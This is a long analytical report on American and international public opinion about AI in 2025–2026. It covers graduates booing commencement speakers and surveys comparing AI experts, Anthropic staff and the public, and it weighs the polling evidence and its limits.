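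The job market was poor for recent graduates. At the end of 2025, 5.7% of them were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers, according to Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026). Graduates usually have the lower rate. Axios adds that AI gets too much of the blame.

Damage to creative work came up at UCF. "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" asked Madison Fuentes, a creative writing graduate, in News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI* (2026). But she also said that AI was taking away job opportunities, so her complaint was also largely about work. None of the graduates quoted here objected that AI writes badly or makes ugly pictures. Dislike of AI-generated content may have made the crowd more willing to boo, but there is little sign of it in these interviews.

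Other graduates resented hearing AI promoted as inevitable. In KSL's article, Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate, said Schmidt's speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever", referring to Google's chatbot. Fortune reported that the crowd booed when Schmidt said there was no question that AI would shape the world. Maitraye Das, who studies students' use of AI at Northeastern University, told the magazine that students hear a "corporate mouthpiece narrative" from technology executives while fearing they won't find a job.

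Several complaints don't fit any of these three groups. Malone found it galling that a university which penalised students for using AI had invited a champion of it. Gill mentioned environmental damage and the enrichment of billionaires. Maggie Simmons, a student at the University of Denver, mentioned harm to Black and minority communities.

Of these people, only Wargo told a reporter that she had booed a speaker. Simmons and Gill were commenting on ceremonies at other universities. Dillon Delaney, a UCF graduate who found Caulfield's speech "tone deaf", said he hadn't booed but understood why others did, according to the Miami Herald's *UCF graduates boo ‘tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*. So the reasons come mostly from sympathisers, and nobody has asked a random sample of a booing crowd why they booed.

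### The petition at Marquette

Students at Marquette objected well before their ceremony. On 23 February the university announced that its speaker would be Chris Duffey, a former student who leads AI work at the software company Adobe. More than 200 accounts posted disapproving comments under the Instagram announcement, according to the student newspaper Marquette Wire (2026), and a petition asked for a different speaker.

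Some Marquette students said the choice of Duffey as graduation speaker betrayed the university's Jesuit values, and others complained that their professors told them not to use AI. Elena Metinidis, who reported the story, interviewed eight students, and four of them independently called the choice "a slap in the face". She explains in *Marquette students are criticizing its choice for a graduation speaker* (Kokal, 2026) that students had never heard of Duffey and were angry with the university for giving AI a platform.

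This makes Marquette better evidence of objections to AI than a burst of booing, because the students had weeks to think, were not swept up in a crowd's reaction, and had nothing personal against the speaker. Still, people who sign petitions and post angry comments, like those who boo, are not a representative sample of students.

The university kept Duffey, arguing that he would inspire graduates to use AI responsibly. In May he told them that "only you can decide what should be done" with innovation, a much gentler message than Borchetta's. Wargo and students around her booed him anyway.

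### Why the Arizona crowd booed before Schmidt mentioned AI

The boos in Arizona began as soon as Schmidt took the stage, according to Axios, and student groups had campaigned against him for reasons unrelated to AI. His former partner Michelle Ritter had accused him of sexual assault in a lawsuit. Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* reports that Schmidt denies the allegations and that a judge sent the dispute to arbitration. Flyers urged students to boo or turn their backs to show that they did not support giving abusers a platform, according to The Daily Beast.

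Students also objected to Schmidt because his name appears in the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Before the ceremony, The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper, noted that the files contain emails and invitations but leave the extent of any connection unclear. Appearing in the files doesn't imply wrongdoing. Malone said people near her shouted "Epstein files!" during the speech.

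AI may also have been a reason for the campaign against Schmidt. VCPost's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026), relaying AZ Central, reports that organisers cited both the lawsuit and his support for large AI projects, and that a petition against him gathered more than 1,200 signatures.

The boos grew louder each time Schmidt mentioned AI, which is better evidence of how graduates feel about AI than the booing as a whole. But a crowd that is already booing needs little encouragement to get louder. NTD's *Former Google CEO Gets Booed at Graduation Ceremony Over Remarks About AI* reports that Schmidt also had to ask for quiet while urging graduates to listen to diverse perspectives, including those of immigrants. Using the Arizona clip to show how young people feel about AI without mentioning the lawsuit leaves out important context.

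The UCF speech is easier to interpret because the same audience had listened quietly to Caulfield until she brought up AI. In *Three Thoughts on Booing AI at Commencements*, writing professor Steven Krause (2026) argues that students were booing billionaires who told them the future belonged to AI, not AI itself. That may be true of Schmidt, but it fits UCF less well, because Caulfield works for a property company and her graduates cheered when she recalled a time before AI.

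### How far one crowd represents a generation

A minority of a crowd can boo loudly enough to interrupt a speech. If one in ten of the Arizona graduates had booed, that would have been about 1,000 people. People who agreed with Schmidt had no equally noticeable way to show it, and some of those who booed may just have been joining in.

Caulfield's audience was also unusual because it had studied subjects such as writing and media, in which AI can already do some of the work. UCF holds separate ceremonies for different colleges, and more than 10,000 students graduated there over two days, according to Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her*. She didn't give the same speech to UCF's engineers, so we can't compare the reactions to see how much the subject of a degree matters.

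News coverage is also selective. American colleges hold thousands of ceremonies each year, and a speech about AI that draws no reaction doesn't become a viral clip. Online polls about the clips have a similar problem. When News 6 asked its Instagram followers about AI, 88% chose "get it out of here". In a New York Times/Siena poll that same month, a much smaller share of registered voters aged 18 to 29, 47%, thought AI was mostly bad. Krause notes that this was the highest share of any demographic group.

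Some speeches about AI were popular that spring. On 1 May, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak told graduates of Grand Valley State University in Michigan that they all had AI, meaning "actual intelligence". They cheered, according to Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026). Mantella, who was on stage with him, thinks he succeeded because he affirmed the value of human intelligence. But the line complimented the graduates, so their cheers don't show that they liked AI.

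The speech by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a better counterexample. On 10 May he told graduates of Carnegie Mellon University, which is known for computer science, that AI would change every industry and do more good than harm. He also warned that someone who used AI better than they did might replace them. That was at least as blunt as anything Caulfield said, but Axios reported no audible objection.

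Carnegie Mellon's graduates may have better prospects in AI, may admire Huang, or may have disagreed in silence. Not all computer science students welcome AI, since one of the Marquette students who criticised the choice of Duffey was majoring in the subject. But Huang's reception shows that not every graduating class booed a speaker for praising AI.

Not every protest against a technology executive was about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that some Stanford graduates walked out on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in June over the company's alleged collaboration with the Israeli government.

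### The charge of hypocrisy

Students who boo AI may also use it for their homework. Fortune cites a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57% of American college students used AI for coursework weekly and 20% used it daily. It also quotes Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University in Canada and is convinced that many of his students cheated with AI on a final exam.

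These figures don't show that the same people used AI and booed talk of it. If 57% of students use AI weekly, the 43% who don't are more than enough to account for the booing. Gallup's survey of Generation Z suggests that anger about AI is much more common among people who never use it than among daily users. Some graduates must have both used AI and booed, but nobody knows how many.

A person who does both isn't necessarily inconsistent. Government Technology's opinion article *What Graduation Ceremonies Prove About AI Skepticism* responds to the charge by distinguishing a product's usefulness to someone from its effect on society. A commuter can drive to work and still want fewer cars in the city, because leaving her own car at home would make her late without clearing the roads.

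Das found similar reasoning among students, who feared that AI would weaken their critical thinking but kept using it because they expected to fall behind classmates who used it. A student who gives up AI alone spends more time on every assignment and doesn't bring back entry-level jobs. A student could therefore reasonably keep using AI while preferring a rule that restricted everyone. Krause says none of his students has disagreed with readings on the need to regulate AI.

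The reply works less well for cheating. Competition may explain why a student secretly submits an AI-written essay, but doing so is still dishonest, and it weakens the student's standing to complain that AI is degrading education. Shelley holds students responsible for cheating but also puts some of the blame on universities that promote AI.

Students have made the same charge against their colleges. Glendale graduates told The Arizona Republic that their courses had strict rules on AI. One said that students caught using it could be expelled, yet the college used it to read their names. This is irritating but not quite a contradiction, because a student who has AI write an essay misses the practice it was meant to give, while nobody learns anything by reading out a list of names. Marquette's critics have a stronger case, because the university honoured an advocate of AI before it had settled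 on its own AI policy.

### Refusing to use AI

Some young people avoid AI altogether. Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, quotes Sharon Freystaetter, who left a technology job over ethical concerns. She said everyone in her immediate circle was "actively against it" except friends in computer science. Tangermann also quotes an editorial in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper arguing that AI "cannot coexist with education". Both appeared before the May ceremonies, so neither was a response to the booing.

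Tangermann also cites a survey in which 44% of Generation Z workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey came from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. "Sabotage" included refusing to use AI tools, but also typing confidential company information into chatbots. That is careless use of AI, so the 44% isn't a count of workers who refuse to use it.

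There is little sign of a growing boycott. The share of Generation Z who never use AI barely changed between Gallup's two surveys. The campus campaigns were mostly about who should speak at graduation, and neither the Arizona nor the Marquette petition succeeded. Marquette has since planned a year of public discussions about AI for 2026–27, but its *AI Events and Training* presents them as a response to Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject and doesn't mention the protests.

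### The November 2026 midterms

Krause hoped the graduates would turn their boos into votes. Young people did swing heavily towards the Democrats in November, but they gave other reasons. In the Associated Press's survey of more than 100,000 voters, those under 30 were more likely than older people to call the cost of living crucial to their vote and to oppose military action against Iran. About six in ten said they had voted partly to oppose President Trump. *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year* (Swenson, Rankin and Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) mentions AI data centres as a motive for some young voters but gives no figure for AI.

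AI isn't needed to explain the size of the swing either. Early exit polls gave Democrats 73% of voters under 30 and Republicans 25%, a lead of 48 points. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the lead was 49 points (72% to 23%), according to Deckman's *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (2026). She warns that exit polls are provisional, and Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026) reports a smaller lead. Fortune also puts turnout among people aged 18 to 29 at 27%, so most young people who disliked AI presumably didn't vote.

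AI could still have influenced some votes indirectly. A graduate who can't find work and blames AI might tell a pollster that the economy decided her vote. But a voter who wanted to restrain AI had no obvious party to choose. Krause points out that Michigan's Democratic governor supported new data centres, while prominent figures on the right, such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, had criticised AI. To find out whether AI changed anyone's vote, pollsters would have to ask young voters about AI separately from the economy, and ask how they voted last time.

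## AI experts and company staff compared with the public

People who work on AI are far more optimistic about it than the American public is. In 2024, 56% of AI experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. The two groups disagree both about what AI will be able to do and about whether the results will be good. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because pollsters have rarely asked experts the same questions more than once.

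### How Pew found its experts

The 2024 figures come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October.

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew Research Center made one. It collected the names of everyone who had presented or published work at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included the large machine-learning research conference NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and a conference on fairness and accountability. After removing people who lived abroad, Pew had 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them and invited all of those people to take its survey.

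About 13% of those invited took part. Few people responded to the first invitations, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin, and then offered a $25 gift card after testing whether it increased responses.

Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers as it does the public's, because there are no reliable figures on how many experts are women, work for companies or belong to other groups. The results therefore describe only the people who answered. The published margin of error of 3.1 points accounts for chance variation, but not for the possibility that enthusiasts were more willing to reply.

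That possibility can't explain most of the gap. For everyone Pew invited to have been only as positive as the public, the share *x* of positive people among those who didn't answer would have to satisfy

0.13 × 56 + 0.87 × *x* = 17, so *x* ≈ 11%.

Of the experts who replied, 56% were positive, and the share among those who didn't reply is unlikely to have been as low as 11%. A more serious limitation is that many people who build AI never present at a conference, so these experts don't represent the industry's engineers.

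| Answer (%) | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the US over 20 years: positive | 56 | 17 |
| Effect on the US over 20 years: negative | 15 | 35 |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84 | 44 |
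| Positive effect on elections | 11 | 9 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |

The public was more often unsure about AI's effect on the country (16%, compared with 6% of experts), but this does not explain the gap in optimism. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect.

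Experts and the public differ most about work and the economy. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, but 39% expected it to lead to fewer jobs. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of experts held both views. They may think AI will improve the jobs that remain.

Experts were also more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. Pew Research Center reports that 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, while 38% of experts and 23% of the public expected fewer for lawyers. The public was more worried about teachers' jobs.

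### Does the experts' sex ratio explain the gap?

Men are more positive about AI than women are, and most of Pew's experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Since the overall figure was 56%, the share of men *m* can be worked out from

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56, so *m* ≈ 74%.

If half the experts had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive, compared with 17% of the public. This would have narrowed the 39-point gap by only 6 or 7 points. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a good effect.

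The difference between men and women was much larger among experts than among the public, where it was 10 points. Male experts were 41 points more positive than men in the general public, and female experts were 24 points more positive than women in the general public. Among experts, 58% of men and 30% of women thought they would at some point trust AI to make important decisions for them.

Working on AI, or having chosen to, seems to matter more than education or income in explaining why experts and the public differ. Experts are probably also better educated and better paid, but in Pew's February 2026 survey of adults, only 23% of people in upper-income families expected AI to be good for society, and no group in the published tables went above 30%. Pew's survey can't separate the effect of working on AI from the effect of who chooses to, since people who expect little good from AI are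 less likely to make a career of it.

Among experts employed by companies, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities, so working at a technology company isn't the main reason for the optimism either. University researchers' careers also depend on AI, but they have less to gain from any one company's success.

The overall figure of 56% is much closer to the university figure than to the company figure, which suggests that most of the experts were academics. Reports that call the 39-point gap one between "Silicon Valley" and the public are therefore inaccurate. The gap between company experts alone and the public was 46 points.

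### Trust in AI companies

University experts are closer to the public than to company experts in how much they trust companies with AI. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. One expert at a private company nonetheless told Pew that responsibility played too small a role in companies' decisions about what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

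The two groups also had similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Most in both groups (62% of adults and 53% of experts) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it well. And 55% of adults and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

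Anthropic found in a late 2025 survey that 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution it asked about. 20% trusted the federal government, the same share trusted international bodies, and 43% trusted independent experts.

Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. Its finding that 71% want the government involved in developing and regulating AI does support policies it promotes, including mandatory safety testing for the most advanced models. But 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans held that view, and Pew and Quinnipiac also found wide support for regulation, so the evidence doesn't come from Anthropic alone.

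About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. These daily users trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than other people did, and they were less likely to want AI development slowed. Still, 74% of them wanted government involvement in AI, a slightly higher share than among the public as a whole.

### Forecasts of what AI will do

To say whether AI will be good for the country, people have to predict its effects and judge whether they are good. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked AI experts and the public only for predictions, such as how much work AI will assist by a given year. Stanford HAI compares the two groups' answers across 68 forecasts.

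The experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. On questions about AI's capabilities, the public's forecasts agreed with the experts' in 9% of cases, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The typical expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the typical member of the public. Experts expected 30% of adults to use an AI companion daily in 2040, compared with the public's 20%.

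Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' forecast for the share of work hours that will involve AI in 2030 as 80%. This is almost certainly a misprint for 18%, because the same chapter puts the gap between experts and the public at about 8 points. Both groups expect people to do most of their work without AI, though the misprint makes their forecasts look far apart.

In some cases, the public expected more than the experts did. It predicted that AI would use more electricity and gave AI a better chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2030.

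Pew's survey also suggests that many people see AI as powerful but not very useful to them. Only 17% of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts. But 40% of adults believed AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of experts considered this unlikely. The public was also more likely to expect AI to cause major harm to humans (35%, compared with 20% of experts).

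### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, expect much faster AI progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of American adults with one of Anthropic's employees, both from August 2026. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
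| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| Average share of their work time AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% |

The second and third rows cover employed adults, and the last covers adults who use AI at work. The average shares in the third row come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary that also describes the study's methods.

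The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults through an opt-in online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department and did not weight their answers. The public could answer "not sure", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Employees did not have that option, though they could skip a question. Sacher and colleagues excluded the "not sure" answers, so the 39% covers only people with an opinion. As a share of all adults, it would be between 31% and 34%.

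The Nobel question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way. Employees could therefore have answered yes whether they dreaded what AI might do or looked forward to it.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers conclude that employees and the public seem to have similar theories of the labour market, and think the groups differ because they have different experience of what AI can do.

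AI agents at Anthropic run for far more hours than employees work, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone with a job like that can easily imagine AI doing most of it, while a nurse or a roofer may have seen nothing similar.

However, finding the same link in both groups doesn't prove that they reason the same way. Some people give high numbers to any question about change, which would link the two answers even if neither group had thought about why AI might cause unemployment. The employees also chose to join an AI company, and most probably expected rapid progress beforehand.

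Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the American economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median result was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At those annual rates, the economy would double in about 13 years and about four and a half years, respectively. These figures depend on Anthropic's model as well as people's answers, and much of the gap comes from how much time each group thinks AI saves.

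Anthropic has an interest in the subject. It sells AI, and it published the study on 16 October 2026, less than four weeks before it began presenting its shares to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. It is now a public company (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A finding that the people closest to the technology expect it to transform the economy helps sell shares. Employees may still have answered honestly, and a link between AI and unemployment isn't good publicity. But the 91% is better read as the opinion of committed insiders than as a neutral forecast.

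### Expecting more from AI without liking it more

These surveys measure different disagreements, which headlines often combine into a single gap between experts and the public.

| Comparison | Main subject | Example (experts or staff, then the public) |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | Whether AI's effects will be good | Good for the country: 56%, 17% |
| Elon University, 2025 | Whether AI will harm human abilities | Harm to decision-making: 30%, 48% |
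| Forecasting Research Institute | What AI will do, and when | Work hours assisted in 2030: 18%, 10% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | What AI will be able to do | Nobel-level discovery by 2030: 91%, 39% |

Elon University's *Poll* reports that American adults expected AI to do more harm than good by 2035 to all 12 human abilities and traits it asked about, such as empathy and curiosity. Experts were less negative about most of the 12. But according to Stanford HAI, 48% of experts expected harm to people's trust in shared values, compared with 41% of the public. Pew also found experts nearly as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections.

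Anthropic's results suggest that learning more about AI's abilities could worsen the public's opinion of it, so underestimating the technology may not be the main reason people dislike it. The people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected more unemployment, so an office worker who came to share the staff's expectations might become more afraid. Nolan writes that Anthropic was built around the fear that AI could end humanity, which shows that people can expect a great deal from AI and also fear it.

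Pew's experts, however, usually approved of AI if they expected a lot from it. One told Pew they were excited about automating code, even though "that's in competition with my job". An experienced engineer with valuable skills can welcome that more easily than a student who hopes to be hired to write the code. The student may be just as convinced that the automation will happen, but has more to lose from it.

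### Explanations for the public's hostility

One reason AI companies and commentators have given for the public's dislike of AI is that people who haven't used it much fear it more. Anthropic found in late 2025 that 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that using AI may give people skills that make it less threatening, or may show them its limitations.

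The second suggestion fits poorly with Anthropic's later study, in which the staff who used AI most expected it to do the most. Users also already differ from non-users. Nearly two-thirds of people who used AI daily at home and at work described themselves as early to try new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably explains why they worry less about AI in general. But Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used AI for more hours were more afraid of losing their own jobs to it.

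Young adults use chatbots the most, so unfamiliarity is an especially weak explanation for their views. Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI did not expect more harm from it than others did, which weakens the case that alarming news coverage shaped young adults' views.

The industry's own warnings are a more convincing cause. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026) writes that AI companies have spent years predicting that their products will make large numbers of people economically obsolete. He calls this "an odd marketing pitch", though he thinks the companies sincerely expect it. Smith, an economics writer who lives in San Francisco, says almost everyone he knows in technology believes AI's main economic effect is to displace workers, but most have no concrete argument for this.

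If Smith is right, people who fear for their jobs may simply believe what AI executives say. Experiments support this only weakly, since forecasts of job losses made people more worried but their effects varied. Smith's acquaintances also seem more pessimistic than Pew's experts, only 39% of whom expected fewer jobs. Pew surveyed them two years earlier, when AI could do much less, so they may have changed their minds.

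Other people think the public understands AI well enough but doesn't expect to share in the gains. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. The share who expected AI to speed up economic growth was 10 points larger than the share who didn't, but the share who expected it to create more jobs was about 30 points smaller than the share who didn't. Berkowitz suggests that opinion of AI may be so negative because people expect growth without new jobs.

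That is evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because many people accept the technologists' claim about growth and still object. Their position is also reasonable. If AI doubles a company's output and the company then employs half as many people, the economy grows, but the people who lost their jobs are worse off unless they find good new ones or the government shares out some of the profit.

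Some of Pew's experts made a similar point about who benefits. One Black expert told McClain and colleagues that mainly men were investing in these technologies and excited about them, and that underrepresented groups are always affected first when technology replaces people. Pew interviewed only 30 experts at length, so it isn't clear how many others would agree.

Another complaint is that ordinary people have no say. The podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society. According to the interview's summary, Pew's surveys show that the public fears AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, while insiders are profoundly optimistic. Some graduates who criticised the speeches in May 2026 likewise resented hearing that AI was inevitable.

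Many experts also think AI designers take some groups' views into account better than others'. In Pew's survey, 75% of experts thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men's views, compared with 44% for women's views. About three-quarters thought so for White adults' views and half for Asian adults' views, while fewer thought so for the views of Black and Hispanic adults.

Teaching people to use chatbots would not answer either complaint. A graduate who can't find a job may already know how to use AI, and more training won't give her a share in the company or a vote on what it builds. To change her mind, technologists would have to offer her some of the gains or control. Anthropic writes that companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide AI's direction, but its survey measures what the public wants without giving the public any power to decide.

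### Is opinion polarising?

Excitement and mixed feelings about AI have both become less common among Americans since 2021 in Pew Research Center's yearly survey, so the public is not splitting into opposing camps.

A simple calculation of how spread out the answers are gives the same result. Count each excited answer as 1, each mixed answer as 0 and each concerned answer as −1. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is then the share of people at either end minus the square of the average. It would be 1 if half the public were excited, half were concerned and nobody was in between. The actual figures, leaving out people who didn't answer, are

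2021: 0.55 − (−0.19)² ≈ 0.51

2026: 0.62 − (−0.44)² ≈ 0.43.

Opinion has therefore become slightly less spread out, as more people now choose the concerned answer. But Pew offers only three answers, so its survey can't show whether feelings have become stronger. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2021 and is furious now would have given the same answer both times.

The Gallup series with Bentley University also shows opinion moving in only one direction. By May 2026, fewer people than before thought AI did more good than harm, and fewer thought it did equal amounts of both. About half of each political party was more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, so opinion has not split along party lines.

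In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Its report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, describes hope and alarm about AI as tensions within each person more than a division between groups. An Israeli lawyer, for instance, saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them without it. Claude users who agree to an interview aren't typical of the public, and people who refuse to use AI may feel far less conflicted.

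Pew's comparison can't show whether experts and the public are moving apart, because Pew has surveyed the experts only once. The public's concern rose from 37% in 2021 to 51% in 2024, which would have widened the gap by 14 points if experts' concern had stayed the same. Concern among the public as a whole has hardly changed since 2024, so any large change in the gap since then would have to come from the experts.

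The few repeated surveys don't show whether the gap is changing either. Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults Anthropic's questions in September 2026, a month after the first survey, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. If the staff's figure stayed at 91%, which left little room to rise, the gap shrank by 5 points. The advertising association IAB also repeated its comparison, but it compared executives' guesses about young people's views with their actual views, and the change was too small to rule out chance.

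Young adults are the group most likely to have moved further from the experts' views. In August 2024, 39% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of Pew's experts. By June 2026, the figure for under-30s was 55%. If the experts' views haven't changed, the gap has grown from 24 points to 40. It would have stayed the same only if the share of concerned experts had risen to 31%. That could have happened, since AI has advanced quickly and some experts may find it more alarming than they did.

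## How young people's views differ between countries

In most countries with published polling by age, young adults worry less about AI than older people do. The United States was already unusual in early 2025, when its young adults were nearly as worried as older Americans. Concern among Americans under 30 has risen since then. There is less evidence from 2026, but in Europe too, young people may now fear losing work to AI more than older people do.

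### Concern by age in 25 countries

Between January and June 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries its yearly question about concern and excitement over AI. The table shows the 19 countries where *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a statistically significant difference in concern by age. The last column comes from a separate question in the same report.

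| Country | More concerned than excited, ages 18–34 (%) | Ages 50 and over (%) | Gap (points) | Trust own country to regulate AI, all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 54 | 7 | 44 |
| Australia | 42 | 57 | 15 | 65 |
| Canada | 36 | 51 | 15 | 64 |
| Italy | 34 | 58 | 24 | 37 |
| Brazil | 32 | 60 | 28 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 46 | 15 | 57 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 41 | 15 | 68 |
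| South Africa | 26 | 35 | 9 | 64 |
| Argentina | 25 | 51 | 26 | 33 |
| France | 25 | 42 | 17 | 47 |
| Mexico | 25 | 43 | 18 | 50 |
| Poland | 24 | 44 | 20 | 53 |
| Spain | 24 | 45 | 21 | 55 |
| Sweden | 24 | 36 | 12 | 55 |
| Hungary | 23 | 40 | 17 | 56 |
| Germany | 20 | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Greece | 18 | 59 | 41 | 22 |
| Israel | 14 | 29 | 15 | 72 |
| Japan | 14 | 38 | 24 | 41 |

The older group was more concerned in all of these countries. The age groups did not differ significantly in the other six: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey.

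Among young people, concern was highest in the United States, at 22 percentage points above the median of 25% for the other 18 countries. Older Americans were about 10 points above the median for their age group in those countries, which was between 43% and 44%. Concern was higher still among the over-50s in Brazil, Greece, Italy and Australia.

The samples outside the United States averaged about 1,200 people. If a quarter of them were under 35, each figure for young people has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 5-point difference between young Americans and young Australians could easily be due to chance, but the 29-point difference between young Americans and young Greeks could not.

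Pew's survey methods might also affect the comparison. It surveyed Americans and Australians mainly online, and everyone else by telephone or in person. People may be less willing to express concern about AI to an interviewer, which would make young people in the other countries look less worried than they are. But the same reluctance should affect older people, and a larger share of older Greeks and Italians than of older Americans said they were concerned, even though they were speaking to interviewers.

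In ten of the countries, including Greece, older people were also less likely to answer the question. Pew counts people who didn't answer in the total, so leaving them out would raise the older group's figures and widen most of these gaps.

Israel is the clearest example of a country where young people are positive about AI, not just less worried than older people. Among Israelis under 35, 46% were more excited than concerned and 14% were more concerned than excited. Among those aged 50 and over, 15% were more excited and 29% were more concerned.

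Young people had heard more about AI than older people in nearly every country surveyed, so awareness doesn't explain why young Americans stand out. In Japan, 77% of young people had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 60% in the United States, yet young Japanese were less than a third as likely as young Americans to be mainly concerned about it.

The survey is a limited test of whether the American pattern holds in other countries. It had no question about whether AI will harm society over the next 20 years, the question on which young Americans are the most pessimistic age group. It also predates the latest rise in concern among young Americans, and young people elsewhere may have grown more worried since.

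The polling firm Ipsos has more recent but less detailed figures. *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of Ipsos' yearly AI Monitor, covers 32 countries. On average, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and most likely to be excited about it (56%), so at least 8% were both. Ipsos asked about each feeling separately, while Pew offers a middle answer, so young people can be the most nervous group in Ipsos' survey and the least likely to be mainly concerned in Pew's.

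Young people were barely more nervous than adults overall, who averaged 50%. Ipsos also found that attitudes had changed little since 2023, but an average across 32 countries could hide young people becoming much more nervous in one country.

### Optimism in Asia and who answers online surveys

Most comparisons between Asia and the West use national averages. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries for the 2025 AI Monitor, which Stanford HAI reports. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about products that use AI, and fewer than half were nervous about them. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% across all 30 countries.

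More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, though not necessarily for the better.

Europeans are wary of AI, but views in Germany and France have become more positive. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. In Britain, 62% of people were nervous about such products and 29% were excited in the 2026 edition of the survey, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

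A larger survey found a similar divide between richer and poorer countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 and partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to trust AI systems (57% compared with 39%) and to accept their use (84% compared with 65%). Younger people were more trusting across the whole sample, but this doesn't show whether they were more trusting in each country.

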